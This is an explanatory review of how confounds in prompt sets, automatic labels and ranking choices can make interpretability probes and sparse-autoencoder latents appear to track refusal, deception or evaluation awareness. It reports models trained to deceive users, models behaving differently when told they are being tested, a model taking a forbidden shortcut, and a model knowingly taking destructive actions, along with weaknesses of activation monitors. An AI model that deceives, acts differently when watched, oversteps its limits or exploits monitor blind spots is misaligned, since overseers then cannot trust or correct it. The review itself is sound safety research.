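# Confounds in feature discovery: how prompt sets, automatic labels and sign filters produce apparent behavioural features in language models

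## How does a feature-discovery pipeline work, and where can it go wrong?

Feature discovery is the search for quantities inside a trained language model that track something recognisable, such as a topic, a language, or a behaviour like refusing a request, deceiving a user or noticing a test. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. In a toy model, the activation of the word "sorry" at one layer might be (0.2, −1.3, 0, 2.1), but in real models the list has thousands of numbers. A feature is any quantity that researchers read from activations and take to represent something. A behavioural feature is one they take to track what the model does, not just what the text looks like.

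Researchers usually find a behavioural feature by comparing texts in which the behaviour occurs with texts in which it does not, and looking for what differs most inside the model. But the two groups of texts may differ in other ways. If every refusal in the collection begins with "I'm sorry" and no helpful answer does, researchers can't use these texts to tell a detector of apologies from a detector of refusals. The apology is then a confound, which is a property that differs between the groups along with the behaviour and could by itself explain the difference inside the model.

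Developers already use internal signals of this kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that read a model's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This Google DeepMind work informed the classifiers that Google runs in public versions of Gemini. Interest in monitoring AI agents this way is also growing. Monitors today mostly read an agent's actions and written reasoning, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the same concern as a reason for Anthropic's researchers to work on monitoring activations directly. Audits rely on internal evidence too. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that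 interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware, while taking certain destructive actions, that they were transgressive. Such a claim holds only if the signals behind it respond to awareness rather than, for example, to the vocabulary of destructive commands.

### The steps

Published pipelines differ in detail, but most of them go through these steps:

1. Collect a contrastive prompt set, meaning two groups of texts that should differ only in whether the behaviour is present.
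2. Label each text as showing the behaviour or not. The label may come from a person, from the instruction that produced the text, or from another language model acting as a judge.
3. Run the model on the texts and record its activations at one or more layers.
4. Score every candidate feature by its activation difference: its mean activation on texts with the behaviour minus its mean on texts without it.
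5. Keep the features with the highest scores.
6. Name each one, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active.
7. Steer with it. Researchers add the feature's direction to the activations, or subtract it, and see how the output changes. If the activation is (1, 1) and the direction is (2, 0), steering at half strength gives (2, 1).

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used the first four steps to look for a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters obtained an altruistic and a non-altruistic response to each question, and a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated every response for altruism from 0 to 100. They kept a pair only if the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. Then they averaged the activations over all the tokens of each response and subtracted one group's average from the other's.

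### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

The result of that subtraction is a difference-in-means direction, the vector from the mean activation of one group of texts to that of the other. If refusals average (3, 1) and helpful answers average (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). *Neural Transparency* (2025) applied the same method to personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after checking that the responses showed the trait. The method needs no training and has very few settings to tune, but the vector includes every property that differs on average between the groups. If refusals are also shorter than helpful answers, the direction reflects both refusal and length.

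A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. With weights (2, −1) and a threshold of 3, the average refusal above scores 5 and the average helpful answer scores 1, so the probe separates them. Training sets the weights so that the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Kramár and colleagues note that a probe needs very little extra compute, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. They also found that probes are fragile when the texts in use differ from those in training. For example, probes trained on short inputs generalised poorly to long ones.

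A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Each unit is a latent, and each latent has its own direction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the standard form. An encoder computes one number for each latent and replaces negative numbers with zero:

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

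Here x is the activation, and w_i and b_i are weights that the SAE learns. A decoder then adds up the latents' directions d_i, each multiplied by its latent's activation, together with a constant vector:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training penalises the squared distance between x and x̂. A second penalty grows with the latents' activations, which keeps most of them at zero. For example, an SAE might reconstruct the activation (2.4, 0.5) as 1.2 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1), with every other latent at zero. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, but roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token.

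An SAE supplies candidate latents in advance, so discovery means ranking them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ranked 2.1 million latents to study why GPT-4o, after further training on bad advice in one narrow field, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared two models rather than two sets of texts, running the original and the retrained GPT-4o on the same 44 prompts and computing how much each latent's average activation had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. They interpreted these ten only after selecting them, and named the most effective one "toxic persona". They propose using such interpretability audits as an early warning of misbehaviour.

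Holding the prompts fixed removes only one source of confounds. Training on bad advice also changes a model's tone and subject matter, which may make a latent rise. Comparing against the models that Wang and colleagues trained on correct advice in the same fields helps check for this.

### Two ways to score a difference

A raw activation difference depends on the scale of the feature, so a difference of 2 may be huge for one latent and trivial for another. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing the difference between the two means by their pooled standard deviation. If the means are 5 and 3 and the pooled standard deviation is 2, then d = 1. With n₁ and n₂ texts in the groups and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the pooled value is

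s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, scored latents mainly by Cohen's d. They took each latent's highest activation on any token in each text, compared these values between reasoning and non-reasoning texts, and kept the 100 latents with the largest d for further testing. They follow the usual convention that a d of 0.8 or more is a large effect.

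AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two positives score 4 and 2, and two negatives score 3 and 1. The positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not indicate where to set an alarm threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.957. With the threshold set to keep false alarms within 5%, the monitor caught only 64% of positive cases.

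Both scores compare numbers across two labelled groups. Neither contains any information about why the groups differ.

### How a confound produces a difference

A small model makes the problem exact. Let B be 1 if the behaviour occurs in a text and 0 if it does not. Let C be 1 if some cue is present, such as an apology or a multiple-choice layout, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a feature's activation is

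f = αB + βC

where α is the feature's response to the behaviour and β its response to the cue. On texts with the behaviour, the mean activation is α + β P(C=1|B=1), since the cue appears in a share P(C=1|B=1) of them. On texts without it, the mean is β P(C=1|B=0). Subtracting gives the activation difference:

α + β[P(C=1|B=1) − P(C=1|B=0)]

A feature with α = 0 and β = 1 responds to the cue but not to the behaviour. If the cue appears in 90% of the texts with the behaviour and 10% of those without it, the activation difference is still 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The feature's standardised scores are also high. Its standard deviation within each group is 0.3, so its Cohen's d is about 2.7, more than three times the threshold for a large effect, and its AUROC is 0.90 if ties count as half.

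| Feature | Cue rate with behaviour | Cue rate without | Activation difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only (α = 0.8, β = 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Cue only (α = 0, β = 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Cue only (α = 0, β = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Behaviour, and the cue lowers it (α = 0.8, β = −1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The activation difference is the same in the first two rows, although one feature responds only to the behaviour and the other only to the cue. Balancing the cue across the groups, as in the third row, removes the false signal. The last row shows a less familiar problem, in which a feature that responds to the behaviour can drop out of the ranking because the cue shifts its activation difference in the opposite direction.

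Collecting more texts of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of 0.8. Testing on held-out texts from the same collection doesn't help either, because the cue rates there are the same. In the extreme case, where the cue is present in every text with the behaviour and absent from all the others, the activation difference is α + β, and no amount of such data will separate α from β. This is called perfect aliasing. The labels "behaviour" and "cue" agree on every example, so nobody can tell from the data which one a probe learned. Adding texts that contain only one of the two does help. Comparing texts with and without the behaviour gives α if all of them contain the cue, and comparing texts with and without the cue gives β if all of them lack the behaviour.

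The model is simpler than real text in at least two ways. It adds the effects of behaviour and cue, so it cannot represent a feature that responds only when the two occur together. Real text also always contains many cues, each adding its own term to the difference, and experimenters can balance only the cues they have thought of.

### Where error enters

Errors can come in through the texts, the labels or the selection.

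The choice of texts determines how often each cue appears. Templeton and colleagues found that the latents most active on a single prompt often reflected its syntax, its punctuation or particular words. They therefore searched with sets of prompts, and often added "negative" prompts to rule out latents that were also active when the concept was absent. Larger sets of texts can still leave such cues in place. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes a probe trained to tell test questions from ordinary user requests, which classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests once they were laid out like a benchmark. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in models, shows a similar problem in deception research. Two published deception probes raised false alarms on honest texts written to keep surface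 features common in deceptive ones.

Labels matter because the pipeline never sees B. It sees a label L, and the activation difference is really

α[P(B=1|L=1) − P(B=1|L=0)] + β[P(C=1|L=1) − P(C=1|L=0)]

If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, the first bracket falls from 1 to 0.8 and the behaviour's contribution shrinks by a fifth. Systematic errors are worse. A judge that marks any sinister-sounding text as deceptive raises the second bracket, creating a confound that may not have been in the texts. Judges are also sensitive to settings that look minor. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same model outputs under different configurations, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted. The cut-off of 50 in *Persona Vectors in Games* is one such setting.

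The selection step determines which of the surviving differences researchers examine. Ranking by size can easily put a consistent cue ahead of a real but modest response to the behaviour. With the cue rates above, a cue-only feature at 0.8 ranks ahead of a purely behavioural one with α = 0.5. The results also depend on the direction of the ranking. Wang and colleagues took the latents that rose most after training on bad advice, whereas OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* took those that fell most and found latents for a helpful assistant. A sign filter, which keeps only positive or only negative differences, therefore partly determines which features the pipeline finds.

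### What it takes to track a behaviour

Ma and colleagues set out criteria for a genuine reasoning feature that also apply to other behaviours. The feature should be reliably active when the behaviour occurs and much less active when it does not. It should not activate on texts that contain only the cues, such as a passage that uses "therefore" but contains no reasoning. Paraphrasing a text in a different vocabulary and tone, while keeping its content, should barely change the feature's activation. In terms of the formula, α must be clearly above zero and β close to zero for every cue that a critic can reasonably propose. An ordinary contrastive score tests only the first of these requirements, and tests it badly, because it combines α and β.

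These criteria don't establish which behaviour a feature tracks. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A latent that activates on every discussion of deception, however worded, may pass all the tests for that topic without indicating whether the model is deceiving anyone.

Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict, and it is probably stricter than some purposes require. A monitor that detects a cue can be useful as long as the cue accompanies the behaviour. It stops being useful when users change their wording or the inputs change form, and its score on the original texts does not predict this failure. Gupta and colleagues sensibly hold that the evidence should match the claim, so a claim about what a model does needs less support than one about the internal mechanism that caused it.

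## Can a prompt set make a format or topic detector look like a behavioural feature?

Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Researchers looking for a refusal feature therefore tend to compare harmful requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered, and any difference between these groups reflects harm as well as refusal. This comparison fills only two of the four cells, or combinations of harm and refusal. It omits harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

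The table shows the mean activation of three imaginary latents in each cell.

| What the latent responds to | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harm and refusal together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the usual comparison, all three latents have an activation difference of 1 because they differ only in the two middle columns. A factorial design fills every cell, so researchers can distinguish the latents by measuring the effect of refusal separately among harmful and harmless requests. Both effects are 0 for the harm latent and 1 for the refusal latent. For the latent that needs both harm and refusal, the effect is 1 among harmful requests and 0 among harmless ones. The additive formula f = αB + βC cannot represent that latent, but four cells are enough to identify it.

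Filling the cells doesn't remove every confound, because researchers can't assign refusals at random and each new cell can bring its own cues. The harmful requests a model answers are probably milder or less openly worded than those it refuses. The harmless requests it refuses probably contain alarming words such as "kill".

### How refusal studies choose their groups

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues computed the difference-in-means direction from harmless to harmful instructions and called it a refusal direction. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Researchers still use this method. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applied it to 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The method groups prompts by harmfulness and assumes that models refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless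 ones. The two groups also come from different datasets, so the direction can include any difference in wording between AdvBench and Alpaca.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the method and also examined one of the empty cells, harmless prompts that the model refused. At layer 11 the direction cleanly separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones, but the refused harmless prompts lay among the answered ones. A refusal detector would have grouped them with the other refusals. The pattern fits either a harm detector or a feature that is active only when a prompt is both harmful and refused. Distinguishing the two would require harmful prompts that the model answers.

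Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models have one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Their method depends on which position in the prompt the activations come from. *HARC* (2026) adopts this method and computes both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, taking the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at a token after the instruction. Because the prompts are the same for both, they don't justify naming one direction "harmfulness" and the other "refusal".

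The reason has to come from other evidence, and Zhao and colleagues offer some from steering. Steering along the harmfulness direction could lead models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. A follow-up, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), found the two directions nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.16 (1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular). Steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. It reversed none of Llama-3.1-8B's in a stricter test that matched the size of the push and added a random direction for comparison, although a less strict test had suggested 23%. The follow-up's causal evidence therefore comes from only one model. The paper also found that refusal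 depended on harm in two of four models and on broader moral content in another, while the result for the fourth was unclear. So even a direction that does not track refusal may track something wider than harm.

Another way to reduce the problem is to test a direction within a single topic. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) describes such a test on six open models. The experimenters built a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out anything related to suicide or self-harm. They used AUROC to measure how well the direction ranked disclosures of suicidal thoughts that a model refused above those it engaged with. All the test prompts are about the same topic, so a detector of that topic alone should have an AUROC near 0.5. A detector of severity could still score higher if models refuse more severe disclosures more often.

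### Refusal latents in sparse autoencoders

Most recent SAE studies begin with the same two cells and try to separate harm from refusal later. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) first computed the direction from harmless to harmful instructions and kept the ten latents in each layer whose directions were closest to it. They then ranked these latents by their estimated effect on the first word of the reply, which in a refusal is often "I", as in "I cannot help".

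They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request. Seven latents in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B appeared in the list for every category. Yeo and colleagues took these to represent refusal and the rest to represent particular kinds of harm. In support, they found that the shared latents had more influence on whether the model refused. However, all seven categories consist of harmful requests, so a latent for harm in general would also appear in every list, and it might well influence refusal too.

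Yeo and colleagues also tested one of the missing cells. They trained classifiers to separate plainly harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them to harmful requests with disguised wording that the model had answered. A classifier that detects refusal should group these with the harmless requests. A probe on the full activations did so for only 3% of them in Llama and 52% in Gemma, so in Llama it had learned something much closer to harm than to refusal. A classifier restricted to the shared latents did better, at 66% and 85%, but the disguise is a confound because latents that respond to openly harmful wording would also be less active on disguised requests. Undisguised harmful requests that the model answers would make a cleaner test.

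Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, ranked latents by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered. They deliberately left out harmful prompts that it answered and harmless prompts that it refused, to keep abnormal behaviour from affecting the ranking, but these are the cases that separate a harm latent from a refusal latent. Only their test set includes all four combinations, with 50 prompts in each. When they steered Gemma-2-9B strongly along any of 11 refusal directions, it refused at least 92% of the prompts, harmful or not. Adding a refusal signal would have this effect, but so might adding a signal that the request is harmful.

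Their refusals that have little to do with harm are more informative. Besides several kinds of unsafe request, their 11 categories include requests that the model lacks the ability to fulfil, requests too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. These partly fill the cell for harmless requests that the model refuses. If the usual recipe isolated refusal, it should give much the same direction in every category, but the direction for general safety refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the one for help with crimes, 0.23 with the one for requests that treat the model as a person, and 0.13 with the one for incomplete requests. Much of the safety direction is therefore specific to unsafe requests.

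Moderate similarities are harder to interpret, because ten of the 11 directions subtract the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose two refused groups have mean activations a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0), and the harmless pool has mean c = (0, 0, 1). These means are all perpendicular, but a − c and b − c have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both subtract c. Joad and colleagues describe similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, but values in that range aren't by themselves evidence of a shared refusal component.

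The categories might also differ in subject. To check, Joad and colleagues had a language model assign each refused prompt to a subject, without telling it the category. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, and technology and health in ten each. They conclude that subject alone cannot explain the differences between the directions. The spread does rule out a one-to-one match between subject and refusal type, but subject can still be a confound if its rates differ between categories. A subject that makes up 30% of one category and 5% of another will still affect the difference between their means.

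Joad and colleagues' other control holds the topic fixed. They had a language model rewrite the 32 refused prompts used to build a direction, so that the prompts kept their subject but invited a different type of refusal. They then rebuilt the direction from the rewrites, steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful prompts, and counted the refusals that gave the intended kind of reason.

| Original → rewritten prompts | Intended reason, before (of 50) | After |
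|---|---|---|
| Safety → capability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety → incomplete request | 14 | 11 |
| Safety → unsupported medium | 6 | 5 |
| Incomplete request → safety | 26 | 33 |
| Capability → safety | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported medium → safety | 26 | 30 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The change in the first row is large and supports this conclusion. Three other changes are gains of only four to seven responses out of 50, and the remaining two are slight changes in the opposite direction. They suggest that the model keeps refusing an evidently harmful request on safety grounds, however it is phrased. If so, harm still influenced the direction after the rewriting.

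### Test questions and ordinary requests

Research on whether models notice tests has similar empty cells. Evaluation prompts usually come from benchmarks, with their fixed layouts, and deployment prompts (what people send a model in ordinary use) come from chats. Devbunova therefore crossed context with format to make a 2×2 design:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the MMLU, ARC and GSM8K benchmarks | ShareGPT messages that the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions |
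| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning dataset | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats with AI assistants |

Devbunova trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of each prompt. As in earlier research, the standard probe was trained on only two cells, benchmark questions and casual chat messages. Another probe was trained on all four cells.

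The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat messages 113, so a probe could have used length to tell them apart. To remove this cue, Devbunova divided the questions into 30 bins by length and drew an equal number of chat messages for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts per group. This matching covers only the standard probe's two training groups. The rewritten messages were slightly longer, and the dialogue lines were shorter.

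The rewriting introduced another cue, because DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer, which benchmark questions leave out. With these leaked answers in place, the standard probe classified 55–70% of the rewritten messages as evaluations. Once Devbunova removed them, the figure rose to 94–95%, so the leaked answers had masked part of the effect of format.

The main results, from layer 24, are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations:

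| Training data | Benchmark evaluation | Casual evaluation | Casual deployment | Benchmark deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe got almost every prompt right in the two cells it was trained on and almost every prompt wrong in the other two. Its error rate on the rewritten messages stayed between 94.3% and 94.6% at all five layers for which Devbunova gives full results. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote chat messages in an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe classified about 0% as evaluations, so formal language wasn't responsible for the errors.

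Devbunova concludes that standard probes mainly track benchmark layout, and that a probe learns the underlying context once training breaks the link between context and format. The evidence about layout is strong for this model, because rewriting the requests while keeping their content raised the share classified as evaluations from none to nearly all.

These classifications may not all be errors. Devbunova labelled prompts by their origin, but a person would also take a four-option multiple-choice question for a test, wherever it came from, and would be unlikely to take the opening line of a dialogue for one. A feature representing "this looks like a test" would give the same results as a format detector. The experiment shows that the probe does not recover a prompt's origin when the layout is misleading. It leaves open whether the model represents that it is being tested, with layout as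 part of the evidence.

The claim about the probe trained on all four cells is weaker. Every deployment prompt originally came from ShareGPT, and every evaluation prompt came from some other dataset. The design therefore separated context from format but not from source, and a probe that had learned to recognise ShareGPT content could get the same scores. The held-out test doesn't rule this out, since it used a random fifth of the same data. The comparison between 94.5% and 7.2% is also uneven, because only one of the probes had trained on rewritten messages.

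One of Devbunova's additional results fits the suspicion about sources. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as an evaluation. Researchers use both datasets to test models, so these are evaluation prompts by the same standard that makes a MuTual line one. A probe that had learned the general idea of evaluation should have flagged at least some of them. Devbunova concludes that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors. A more charitable explanation is that a plainly worded harmful request looks much like a message from a real user.

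Devbunova acknowledges that the study covers one model and only linear probes, and that MuTual is a stand-in for casual evaluation. Testing the four-cell probe on sources absent from training, such as another collection of real chats and another set of informal test questions, would show whether it learned anything beyond its datasets. Drawing both evaluation and deployment prompts from a single source would be better still.

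### When two labels never disagree

Some researchers train truth probes on situations in which a model is expected to be honest, then apply them to a model that has learned to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that perfect aliasing can produce an AUROC below 0.5 on the deceptive model, so a score that low does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

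In the experiment, the system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code the user provides, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The code changes on every trial, so the probe cannot recover the bit just by predicting the letter.

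| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe that predicts the truth and one that predicts the prescribed answer are trained on identical activations and labels, so they learn identical weights. These trials therefore cannot show which of the two the probe detects.

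On rival trials the two labels are opposites, and from this it follows that the probe's two AUROCs sum to one. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and s₀ its score on a random rival trial whose true bit is 0. As a detector of the truth, the probe has an AUROC of

P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so the positive and negative examples change places. As a detector of the prescribed answer, the same probe has an AUROC of

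P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₀ = s₁)

Adding the two gives P(s₁ > s₀) + P(s₀ > s₁) + P(s₁ = s₀). Exactly one of these three events must happen, so the sum is 1. Jayabahu checked the identity on 751 combinations of experiment and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error. This check tests only the code, because the identity follows from the labels alone.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered every rival falsely. A probe fitted on ally trials then had a mean AUROC for truth of 0.006 at the final layer over three training runs and, by the identity, 0.994 for the prescribed answer. On the same held-out activations, a probe fitted on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC for truth of 1.000 in all three runs. The activations therefore still encoded the true answer in a form that a linear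 probe could read.

Aliasing doesn't determine which label a probe will follow. A Llama model and a Mistral model, trained on the same game, learned to give rivals one constant answer whatever the bit was. Probes fitted on their ally trials had AUROCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969. So a truth probe fitted on honest examples isn't always a prescribed-answer probe. Ally trials can't show which kind it is, even if the probe scores perfectly on held-out ones.

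Jayabahu points out that the comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 is flawed because the mixed probe trained on 700 examples, the ally-only probe trained on about 350, and no run used equal numbers. Sample size is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Too little data usually pushes an AUROC towards 0.5, whereas 0.006 is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, and another 350 ally trials would still leave the two labels identical. But the mixed probe also had labelled examples of the situation used in the test, so the experiment shows that the bit was recoverable but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Training a monitor this way may also be difficult in practice, because labelled examples of deception may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

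The prompt states the bit, so a probe said to detect "truth" may only be reading a copy of the prompt that has survived to the final layer. Jayabahu addressed this with a version where the model must work out the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay suggests the probe was reading something the model had computed. But no model reliably deceived rivals in this version, so the main result is still limited to stated bits.

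### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare several models or prompts can fit a new probe for each one or fit a single probe and keep it frozen. When the training labels are aliased, this choice can completely change the result.

Suppose an activation has two entries, the true bit and the prescribed answer. Ally trials are then (1, 1) or (0, 0), and any probe with two positive weights separates them perfectly. Rival trials are (1, 0) when the true bit is 1 and (0, 1) when it is 0. A probe with weights (0.6, 0.4) scores these 0.6 and 0.4, so its AUROC for truth is 1. With weights (0.4, 0.6), the scores swap and the AUROC is 0. Both probes give the same score on every ally trial, so a researcher could not tell from the ally data that a refit had moved from one to the other.

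Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts telling it to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. Truth probes refitted on each prompt's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single frozen probe, fitted on one further prompt, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, the refitted and frozen probes were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe had one of 0.986. A researcher with only the refitted probe might have reported that this prompt made the model hide the truth.

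Differences in behaviour don't account for the spread. The model deceived rivals at nearly the same rate, about 80%, under two of the prompts, but the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

Freezing a probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu took a mixed probe from the version of the game that states the bit and applied it unchanged to the version where the model must work the bit out, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on the second version reached 1.000. The two sets of scores come from different subsets of trials, but the gap is large. The frozen probe would have wrongly suggested that the bit was missing, because it tests only whether the old direction still works. Refitting tests whether any linear direction works. Jayabahu sensibly recommends reporting both results before claiming that a model's representation has changed.

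### Models can notice tests even if a probe cannot

None of this is evidence that models fail to notice tests, and Devbunova explicitly does not claim it is. A probe that responds to layout is a poor measure of whether a model notices tests, but the model may still represent the idea of being tested along another direction, or in a form that no linear probe can read.

Recent models appear to notice tests. Anthropic looked for signs of this in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic counted a transcript only if internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts met this criterion, against 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. These figures depend on internal readouts and a judge model, so the concerns about probes and labels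 apply to them too.

Behavioural evidence doesn't require a readout. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as very tentative, in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when one added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment measures how the model reacts when told about a test, not how often it recognises one by itself.

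High rates of suspicion also make a good contrastive prompt set harder to build. If a model suspected a test in 95% of transcripts, only 50 of every 1,000 transcripts would lack that suspicion. Those 50 would probably also differ from the rest in topic or layout, and a probe trained to separate the two groups could easily learn that difference instead.

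## How much of the result depends on the wording the experimenter chose?

Researchers can avoid differences in topic and layout by using the same tasks in both groups and changing only the wrapper, the wording placed around a task to signal a condition, such as "this is a test". But there are many ways to tell a model that it is being tested, and no rule for choosing among them. If the result changes with the wrapper, a model's reported score depends partly on the wording the researchers chose.

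In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. They used six contrastive prompt sets to compute difference-in-means directions in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then scored the directions on the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as tests and half as deployment. The best AUROC for each set ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The choice of wording matters most when researchers compare models.

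Later studies compared models using a single contrastive set. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the score rises predictably with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and found no such pattern. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

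### Thirty-six versions of one contrast

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how far wording alone could change such a trend. Noël wrote six wrappers that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary deployment, then paired each evaluation wrapper with each deployment wrapper, giving 36 pairs. The task text was byte-for-byte identical in all of them. For each pair, Noël computed one direction per layer by subtracting the mean activation under the deployment wrapper from the mean under the evaluation wrapper.

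Noël scored every direction on the same 400 prompts as the earlier studies, using their measure:

score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

An AUROC of either 0.69 or 0.31 at the best layer gives a score of 0.19, because the score is the absolute difference between the AUROC and 0.5, which doesn't depend on which group ranks higher.

The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models. The table shows their scores for three wrapper pairs. All three pairs use the same evaluation wrapper, which tells the model that human supervisors are watching the session. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

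| Deployment wrapper | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Evaluation awareness appears to grow with model size if the experimenter uses only the agent wrapper, and to shrink if they use only the private-chat wrapper. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive in 21 pairs and negative in 15.

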